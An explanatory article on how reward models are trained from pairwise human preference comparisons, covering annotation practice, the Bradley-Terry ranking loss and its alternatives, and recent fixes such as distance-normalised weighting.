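# Reward models trained on pairwise human preferences: ranking losses and what the scores mean

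## What is a reward model, and why is it trained on comparisons?

A reward model, which some papers call a preference model, is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's response to it and returns one number, the score. The prompt is the text a user gives the language model, such as a question or an article to summarise. Developers intend a higher score to mean a better response. They train the reward model on records of people choosing between two responses to the same prompt, then use its scores to train the language model so that a person doesn't have to judge every attempt.

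The technique is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number that grades the result, and changes so that highly graded actions become more likely. Sometimes ordinary code can supply the number. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers trained no reward model, because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement-learning data. Developers collect human preferences for tasks that a program can't check, such as choosing between two poems, an example Lambert gives in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF.

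*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the approach works with large neural networks. The researchers tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Human judges watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers used 900 of these choices, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula.

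### From comparisons to a trained policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method at OpenAI to short summaries of posts from the website Reddit. The language model in training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Their policy started as a model that they had already trained to imitate human-written summaries. They then went through three steps, which they could repeat:

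1. They sampled summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, its earlier versions and the human-written reference summary, and sent pairs of them to paid labellers, who chose the better one. The dataset they released holds 64,832 of these comparisons.
2. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, adjusting it so that the chosen summary tends to score above the rejected one.
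3. The policy wrote summaries of new posts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO changed the policy so that high-scoring summaries became more probable.

The quantity that the policy maximises in the third step is the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $r(x,y)$ the score. The fraction compares the response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. When Stiennon and colleagues made the penalty very weak, the scores kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less and less.

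A reward model can also improve responses without further training of the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

In the summarisation study, labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time.

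Some developers use an existing reward model instead of collecting comparisons to train their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a public reward model and takes only the prompts from a public comparison dataset. The policy generates new responses to those prompts, and the reward model scores them. No person compares these responses, so human judgement affects the policy only through the scores.

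### How annotators make a comparison

In the summarisation study, the researchers first compared many summaries themselves and then wrote instructions for a larger group of labellers. New labellers did a paid training round, in which they learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some of the pairs, and why. The researchers kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough.

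The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in descending order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers gave no fixed rule for trading one against another. A labeller first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. The labeller then compared the two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other.

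Stiennon and colleagues measured how often two people picked the same summary from a pair, leaving out pairs where either person had no preference. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Who agreed with whom | On which comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller and researcher | Pairs of summaries from one imitation-trained model | 77% ± 2% |
| Researcher and researcher | The same kind of pairs | 73% ± 4% |
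| Labeller and labeller | The reward model's training data | 72% |

The margins are one standard error, so the first two rows do not show that labellers agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. On a subset with enough repeated judgements, taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected one label per pair, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible. Most records in the training data are therefore one person's opinion, and a colleague would have disagreed on roughly a quarter of the pairs.

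Other projects give raters more than two options. The contractors who watched robot clips for Christiano and colleagues could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". It also describes an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, that has no midpoint, so raters must favor one response. Developers commonly reduce all these answers to a chosen and a rejected response before they train the reward model.

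If annotators have to choose a winner, those who see a tie pick a side anyway, and the resulting record looks the same as a clear win. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged the same 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of the cases where two of them differed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

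### Why comparisons and not ratings

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists demonstrations, numerical ratings, written critiques and comparisons as forms of human feedback, and notes that reward models in standard pipelines typically learn from comparisons. A comparison provides one bit of information by recording which of two responses an annotator prefers. If the annotator instead rates the responses 4 and 2, the ratings show which is better and also give some idea of how far apart they are.

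Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this argument in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave a number for every item, and others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. For distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and comparisons derived from numbers 46% of the time. For the areas of circles, the rates were 6% and 18%. Workers also finished the whole city task faster with comparisons, in a median of 84 seconds against 305. Evidently people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The advantage was small in other tasks, though. When workers judged advertising taglines, where no true answer exists, they contradicted each other 29% of the time with comparisons and 31% with ratings.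 The paper's mathematical analysis also shows that, for the same number of judgements, comparisons give the better estimate only if their lower noise makes up for the smaller amount of information they carry.

Ratings are noisy partly because people use the scale differently. A strict annotator's 3 may be a lenient annotator's 4, whereas in a comparison the same annotator judges both responses. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Rankings from comparisons agreed better across experts than rankings from ratings, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 (1 would mean identical rankings). The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. However, the comparisons only put the paintings in order and didn't show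 whether the best of them was excellent or just better than a poor set.

The evidence from text is weaker. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to mark errors in one translation at a time, mark errors in two translations side by side, or choose the better of two translations. On Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 0 is chance, choosing the better translation scored only slightly higher than marking one at a time, with 0.238 against 0.218 for Chinese to English and 0.240 against 0.235 for English to German. Marking errors side by side scored highest, at 0.251 and 0.359. Seeing both translations together seems to have helped more than simplifying the judgement to a choice. The main advantage of the choice task was its cost, which the researchers estimated to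 be about a third lower.

Comparisons are also not always faster than direct ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing than at rating directly, although they found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous. None of these four studies used chatbot answers, so they support using comparisons for reward models only by analogy.

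Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for much the same reason, having found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". They also ran a test in which a program that knew the true reward replaced the human judge. On the robot tasks, a network trained on this program's comparisons did much better than one trained on the true rewards as numbers, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

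### What a single choice leaves out

A comparison records which response an annotator preferred, but not how much better it was. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the examples of fixing a spelling error and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly every annotator would pick the improved response in both cases, and each choice enters the dataset as one win. Annotators can say how much better a response is if asked. Those who also stated how much they would pay for each improvement reported that this took them roughly 6–10% longer.

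A comparison also doesn't record why the labeller made the choice. Stiennon and colleagues give a hard case, a post by a bride who is afraid of breaking down while shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary covers more of the post but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses. The other is entirely accurate but misses the point of the post. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. A record of the majority's choice would not show that they had put coverage ahead of accuracy, and a reward model trained on it would have to learn this from other examples, if it could.

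The record also doesn't include how sure the annotator was. Annotators in the summarisation study reported their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the training used only which summary they preferred. Confidence is different from strength of preference. An annotator can be certain that a response with one fewer typo is better and think the difference trivial, or suspect a serious mistake in one response without being able to confirm it.

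A response labeled "chosen" was preferred to one particular alternative. Lambert points out that both responses in a pair may be wrong, and one is still labeled "chosen".

### How a language model produces a single number

Most reward models are converted language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for each token a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Its output layer turns the hidden state at the last token into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a linear layer that has a single output:

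$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the combined prompt and response, $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The layer multiplies each number in $h$ by its weight and adds up the results. Developers use the last token because these models process text from left to right, so only the final hidden state can depend on the whole response. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe is to discard the outputs at all earlier tokens.

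The rest of the network starts with its weights from earlier training. Stiennon and colleagues added a new linear layer with random weights to the model they had trained to imitate human summaries. *ToolRM* (2025) describes this kind of starting point as typical.

Nothing in the linear layer limits the score, which can be any positive or negative number. To connect scores with choices, developers need a function that turns any number into a probability, and the usual one is the sigmoid:

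$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, and the sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88. The sigmoid of −x is 1 minus the sigmoid of x, so the sigmoid of −1 is about 0.27.

The log-odds reverse the calculation. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability. A probability of 0.5 means even odds and log-odds of 0. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of about 2.2, and a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 and log-odds of about 4.6. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore takes a slightly larger step in log-odds than going from 0.5 to 0.9.

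Reward models normally rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the sigmoid of the score gap between two responses is the probability that an annotator prefers the first. Stiennon and colleagues report score gaps from a test in which labellers made small improvements to summaries. One improved summary scored 1.0 above the original, which corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller would prefer it. Another scored 0.64 below the original, a 35% chance, so the reward model ranked that pair incorrectly. The log-odds of a preference depend only on the gap, so the researchers could shift all the scores after training to make the human-written references average zero without changing any predicted preference.

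## How does a ranking loss turn comparisons into scores?

The Bradley-Terry model converts scores into the probability of a choice. In training, developers already have the choices and need scores that make them likely. They measure the fit with a loss, a number that is high when the scores fit the choices badly, and adjust the reward model's weights step by step to lower it.

### Deriving the loss

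Write $r_c$ for the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ for the score of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the recorded choice is $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$. If annotators choose independently, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities. Maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, selects the weights that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which weights are best, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. For $n$ comparisons, the loss is

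$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_{c,i} - r_{r,i}\big)$$

The loss on a single comparison is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta = r_c - r_r$ is the score gap. This equals $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that both forms appear in published work.

Lambert also warns that maximising the average log-probability is different from maximising the average probability. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A reward model trained to maximise the average probability of the recorded choices would predict A with certainty, because that gives an average of 0.75, while predicting 75% gives only 0.625. With the logarithm, predicting A with certainty gives an infinite loss whenever an annotator chose B. The loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 75%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.10. The logarithm therefore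 makes the fitted gap match the frequency of the choices.

The same formula is a case of logistic regression, the usual statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, which adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a sigmoid. A reward model's last layer computes $w \cdot h + b$ from the hidden state $h$, so the gap between two responses is

$$\Delta = w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$$

and the constant $b$ cancels. Training the last layer alone would be logistic regression with the differences between hidden states as inputs. In practice developers also train the network that produces the hidden states.

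Statisticians designed the Bradley-Terry model for players or teams that meet many times, and gave each one its own score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Websites that rank chatbots still use it this way. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite one such site with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward-model data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for it. A reward model instead computes the score from the text, so training on one comparison also changes the scores of similar responses, including ones no annotator has seen.

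### What one training step does

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the gap changes, and determines how hard a comparison pulls on the scores:

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big] = \sigma(\Delta) - 1$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap $\Delta$ is negative, so widening the gap in favour of the chosen response always lowers the loss. The derivative's size, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, is the probability the reward model assigned to the annotator preferring the rejected response.

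| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| +5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When the reward model ranks a pair wrongly by one point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is almost three times as large as when it ranks a pair correctly by one point. The size of this gradient always stays between 0 and 1, and it shrinks toward 0 as the model scores the preferred response further above the other.

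Training pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down by the same amount. If training could change the two scores directly, with a step of 0.1 times the gradient, a gap of −1 would shrink to about −0.85. A real training step changes the network's weights, so the scores of other responses move as well.

The formula also handles ties. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each video clip. Each half-win raises that clip's score relative to the other's, and the two effects cancel when the scores are equal.

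### Fitting scores to three responses

Suppose annotators compare each pair among three responses, A, B and C, 100 times. A beats B 75 times, B beats C 75 times, and A beats C 90 times. The odds are 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, and the log-odds are 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20. Scores of 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −1.10 for C reproduce all three win rates exactly.

Now suppose A beats C only 80 times. No set of scores fits, because the gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two gaps. The loss is lowest when the pulls on each score cancel, which happens when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A has 155 wins in total, B has 100 and C has 45. Scores of 0.86, 0 and −0.86 give these totals, but they miss every individual win rate by about five points:

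| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 70% |
| B over C | 75% | 70% |
| A over C | 80% | 85% |

The fitted gap between A and B therefore depends partly on how each of them did against C. With three responses, the model has to fit three win rates using only two independent gaps, and with ten responses, it has to fit 45 win rates using nine. Fang and colleagues discuss the extreme case of preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75 times out of 100, all three have the same number of wins, so the best fit gives them equal scores and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

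### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Adding a constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, and with them the loss and the gradient. Because both responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt:

$$\big(r(x,y_c) + k(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_r) + k(x)\big) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

Here $k(x)$ is any number that depends only on the prompt. Scores of 4 for a poem and 1 for a tax calculation do not show that the poem is the better response, because the two were never compared. A score of zero also has no meaning on its own.

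Developers choose a zero point after training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow users' instructions. Its developers added a constant to the reward model's scores so that responses written by their labellers scored zero on average, as in the summarisation study. A positive score is then higher than the average for labellers' responses. Statisticians usually make all the scores sum to zero or set one item's score to zero. All these methods shift every score by the same amount, so they don't remove any arbitrary differences between prompts.

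Unlike shifting the scores, multiplying them by a constant changes the implied probabilities. A gap of 2 implies a probability of 88%, but halving every score reduces the gap to 1 and the probability to 73%, without changing the order. Before training the policy, Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a constant spread, so the rescaled gaps no longer gave the fitted probabilities directly. They also trained several reward models and normalised each model's scores before averaging, so that a model with a larger spread would not dominate the average.

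### Why an unbeaten response has no best score

*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who wins all five games against another. This record is most likely if the winner's chance of winning each game is 100%. The sigmoid reaches 100% only when the gap between the two players' scores is infinite, so widening any finite gap improves the fit. But five games are weak evidence that the loser could never win.

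A theorem Ford proved in 1957 gives the condition for finite best scores to exist. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. The three responses above meet this condition because even C won some comparisons against both A and B. Ordinary reward-model data almost always fail it, because a response that appears in only one comparison has either no wins or no losses.

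A reward model computes scores from text, so changing one response's score also changes others. This helps limit the gaps between scores, because if two similar pairs have opposite labels, widening the gap in one tends to raise the loss on the other. But a large network can memorise its training pairs, including the mislabelled ones. Once the last layer ranks every training pair as labelled, doubling its weights $w$ doubles every gap and lowers the loss again, without changing the order of any two responses.

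The gap between the two scores grows more slowly as it widens. If training moved the gap directly, at a speed equal to the gradient, going from 0 to 1 would take about 2.7 units of time, going from 0 to 5 about 152, and going from 0 to 10 about 22,000. The size of the gaps therefore depends partly on how long training lasts. Lambert reports that developers most often train for a single epoch, showing the reward model each comparison only once, to avoid overfitting (fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones). Stopping then also keeps the gaps from growing further.

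#### Penalties and imaginary games

Regularisation makes large scores costly, so that the best score is finite. A common form, the ridge penalty, adds a multiple of the squared scores to the loss. Glickman gets nearly the same effect by adding imaginary results to the data, a fraction $\delta$ of a win for each side of every pair. If A has beaten B once and there are no other data, the estimated probability that A wins again is

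$$q = \frac{1+\delta}{1+2\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, one win implies a probability of 75% and a gap of 1.10, while five wins out of five imply 92% and a gap of 2.40. With $\delta = 1/98$, a single win implies 99% and a gap of about 4.6. The two single-win estimates differ only because of the developer's choice of $\delta$. In Glickman's other method, every player draws with an imaginary player of fixed strength zero, which also sets the zero point of the scale.

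Developers usually penalise a neural network's weights instead of separate scores. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the strength of such a penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on training comparisons. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) also cites a method that uses prior constraints to stop reward scores from growing uncontrollably during training.

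#### Allowing for wrong labels

People sometimes press the wrong button even when one response is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to

$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

The predicted probability can't go above 95% or below 5%. The change greatly reduces the influence of a label that contradicts a large gap. At a gap of −5, the gradient is about 0.11 instead of 0.99, because under the formula the label is probably a mistake. An unbeaten response still has no finite best score, because the predicted probability keeps rising towards 95% as the gap grows, so a larger gap always fits slightly better. If a response wins 90% of many comparisons with another, the best gap is larger than before, 2.83 instead of 2.20, because random answers account for some of the losses under the formula.

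Label smoothing minimizes the loss at a finite score gap $\Delta$. It changes the target probability that the chosen response won from 1 to $1-\alpha$. The gradient with respect to $\Delta$ becomes $\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\alpha)$, which is zero when the predicted probability equals $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that happens at a gap of 2.20, and training reduces any larger gap.

Label smoothing keeps the score gap finite, but it can make a reward model less accurate. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with and without smoothing and tested them on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs with known winners. Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 70.0% with one base model and from 75.2% to 74.4% with another. They suggest that smoothing further weakened the already weak training signal from pairs of similar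 responses.

### Rankings of more than two responses

Labellers can rank several responses at once, which takes less time than judging every pair separately. The InstructGPT researchers asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36.

At first the researchers mixed all these pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each response appeared in up to eight pairs, so one pass already repeated the same text several times. They then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaged their losses:

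$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved. The method was also faster, because the reward model processed each response once instead of once for every pair that included it. Lambert notes that averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss.

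*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. The researchers found that adding pairs whose result already follows from other pairs can do harm. For example, if hypothesis 1 beats hypothesis 2 and hypothesis 2 beats hypothesis 3, then hypothesis 1 beats hypothesis 3. With such pairs included, accuracy reached nearly 90% on the training data but stayed below 60% on the test data, so the researchers left them out.

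The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a single event instead of breaking it into pairs. It assumes that the annotator picks the best response from all of them, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each stage the probability of picking a response is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. For three responses with scores $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$, the probability of the order A, B, C is

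$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A has a 67% chance of being picked first, and B then has a 73% chance of beating C, so the whole order has a probability of 49%. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability, here 0.72. With only two responses, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

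Plackett-Luce assumes that adding a third response doesn't change the odds between the first two. Fang and colleagues mention the standard objection, the red bus and blue bus problem. Suppose half of travellers drive and half take a red bus. If a blue bus is added that is identical except for its colour, half should still drive and the rest should split between the two buses. The formula instead predicts a third for each option. Near-identical responses to one prompt could cause the same problem.

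Treating all pairs as separate observations also wrongly assumes that pairs from the same ranking are independent. Statisticians have shown that this still produces a usable estimator. This approach also handles incomplete rankings easily. If an annotator ranks one response first and another second but leaves the last two unordered, the ranking gives five ordered pairs, and the unordered pair contributes nothing to the loss.

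### Other losses for the same labels

The sigmoid follows from an assumption about why annotators disagree. Sun and colleagues assume that every response has a fixed true value, which each annotator perceives with some personal error. The annotator chooses the response with the higher perceived value. If the difference between the errors for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model.

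If the difference is normally distributed instead, the probability of a choice is $\Phi(\Delta)$, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $\Delta$. This is the Thurstone or probit model, and its loss is $-\log\Phi(\Delta)$. Near $\Delta = 0$, it differs from the Bradley-Terry model mainly in the unit of the scores, but the two differ more when the reward model is badly wrong. The Bradley-Terry gradient never exceeds 1, while the probit gradient keeps growing with the size of the misranking, so one mislabelled pair can have a large effect. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out that the Thurstone model, like Bradley-Terry, has no finite score estimates when an item never wins or never loses.

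The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-\Delta)$, so it is 2 at a gap of −1 and zero at a gap of 1 or more. Training therefore stops widening a gap once it reaches 1. But the target of 1 only sets the unit for the scores, and a gap no longer corresponds to any particular probability. Developers can also vary the target with how strongly the annotator preferred the response, if the labels record that strength.

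The table shows how hard each loss pulls a gap upwards. A negative number means that it pulls the gap down.

| Loss | Gap −5 | Gap −1 | Gap +1 | Gap +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| Bradley-Terry with label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Probit | 5.19 | 1.53 | 0.29 | 0.000001 |
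| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

#### Classifying each response separately

A developer can also split up the pairs. Every chosen response gets the label "winner" and every rejected response the label "loser", and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and one response. The score is the log-odds that the response is a winner. For one former pair, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_c) - \log\sigma(-r_r)$$

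For a classifier that labels each response as a winner or a loser, a score of zero means a 50% chance of being a winner, and adding a constant to both scores changes the loss. Scores of 0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one give a loss of 0.95. Scores of 3 and 2 have the same gap but give a loss of 2.18, because the classifier assigns the rejected response an 88% chance of being a winner. The rejected response's score has to fall below zero to be classified correctly, even though the two responses are already in the right order.

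The label "winner" also depends on the opponent. A good response counts as a loser if it was compared with an excellent one. The classifier therefore estimates how likely a response is to win against the kind of opponent that appeared in the data. When both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, every prompt supplies one winner and one loser, so the prompt alone can't predict the label. This tends to keep the scores for each prompt centred near zero.

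An advantage is that developers can use any standard classifier, including those that don't process two responses together. They can also train on responses that were labelled good or bad without being part of a pair.

### Is preserving the order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities if its purpose is to find the best response. It only needs to put responses in the right order. If $r$ is the true value of a response and $\hat r$ the learned score, they require that for any two responses

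$$\big(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\big)\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big) > 0$$

The learned scores can then be any increasing function of the true values. If three responses have true values of 1, 2 and 5, best-of-N sampling selects the same response using scores of 1, 8 and 125. But when the policy's objective subtracts a penalty from the score, the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

Annotators make mistakes, so the true order of responses isn't available for training. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more likely to choose correctly the further apart two responses are in value, and prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with their labels will also mostly agree with the true order. Their conditions require the model to match more than 85% of the labels, whereas the InstructGPT reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by the labellers whose comparisons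 they were trained on. The theorem shows that the approach is sound in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that a reward model with 72% accuracy will mostly agree with the true order.

#### The 12,000 experiments

To compare the losses in practice, Sun and colleagues trained reward models under a large number of conditions:

- six language models to write the responses: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra training on example responses
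- two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness
- three ways to select the responses for comparison
- six levels of labelling error
- four amounts of training data, from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons
- three kinds of reward model: a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same kind of network as a winner-or-loser classifier, and a classifier made of decision trees

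The experiment covered 2,592 conditions, each run with five random seeds, for a total of 12,960 runs. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of people. The researchers treated its scores as the true values and added errors so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to new prompts and measured how much this raised the true value.

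The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry networks at every amount of data. The Bradley-Terry loss gave better results only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and its performance fell faster as errors increased. Human labels probably contain enough errors to favour the classifiers. If two annotators agree 73% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is wrong on about 16% of the pairs.

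The simulated labellers made errors at exactly the rates that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, up to a change of unit, so the classifiers' advantage can't come from a wrong assumption about the errors. Real annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as favouring longer responses, and the experiment didn't test either loss on those. The reward models were small networks or decision trees that took fixed numerical summaries of the text as input, so the result may not hold when developers retrain a whole language model. The test also used only best-of-N selection, which depends only on the order of the scores, so better probabilities wouldn't have improved either loss's results.

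Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts, which both losses allow, and got better reward models than by comparing responses to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality, because the labeller made more errors on those pairs. Comparisons across prompts would also link the scores of different prompts, which can otherwise shift independently. However, the labeller was simulated and could score any response. A person may find it much harder to decide whether a recipe is a better answer than a piece of code.

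### Why similar responses have less effect on training

The gradient with respect to the gap depends only on how wrong the prediction is. The change to the network's weights depends on something else as well. For the last layer, the size of the gradient is

$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) \times \lVert h_c - h_r \rVert$$

The second factor is the distance between the hidden states of the two responses. Xie and colleagues, in a paper first released in December 2025, showed that this distance can distort what a reward model learns. The formula is exact for the last layer. For the rest of the network, they proved that a similar product is an upper limit on the size of the update, assuming the network responds smoothly to changes in its weights.

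Suppose the reward model ranks two pairs wrongly by one point each. If the hidden states are 10 units apart in one pair and 1 unit apart in the other, the gradients for the last layer's weights $w$ have sizes 7.3 and 0.73. A pair 10 units apart that the model already ranks correctly by one point has a gradient of size 2.7, so it changes the weights more than the close pair that is still wrong. A change in $w$ also alters the score gap in proportion to the distance, so a gradient step on the distant, wrongly ranked pair corrects its gap 100 times as much as a step on the close pair corrects that pair's gap.

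Two responses can be close together and still differ in an important way. One RewardBench example is a pair of programs for finding a number's largest prime factor that differ by one letter. The correct program checks whether each divisor is prime, while the wrong one checks the original number. Among RewardBench's four categories, reasoning had the smallest average distance between paired responses and the smallest gradients. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs by how wrong the prediction was, the gradients within each group still grew with distance.

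Their correction, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$\frac{\text{running average distance}}{\text{distance of this pair}}$$

Close pairs get more weight and distant pairs less, while the average weight stays near 1. The calculation adds little cost, because the reward model has already computed the hidden states. The researchers trained reward models from two small language models on about 80,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, with the following accuracy on RewardBench:

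| Base model and training data | Average, Bradley-Terry | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

Most of the improvement was in reasoning, and some other results got worse. For example, with Llama and the Skywork data, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 86.0% to 83.8%. Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds on 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback and found gains of 5.2 ± 2.1 points in reasoning and 1.5 ± 0.6 points overall, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run.

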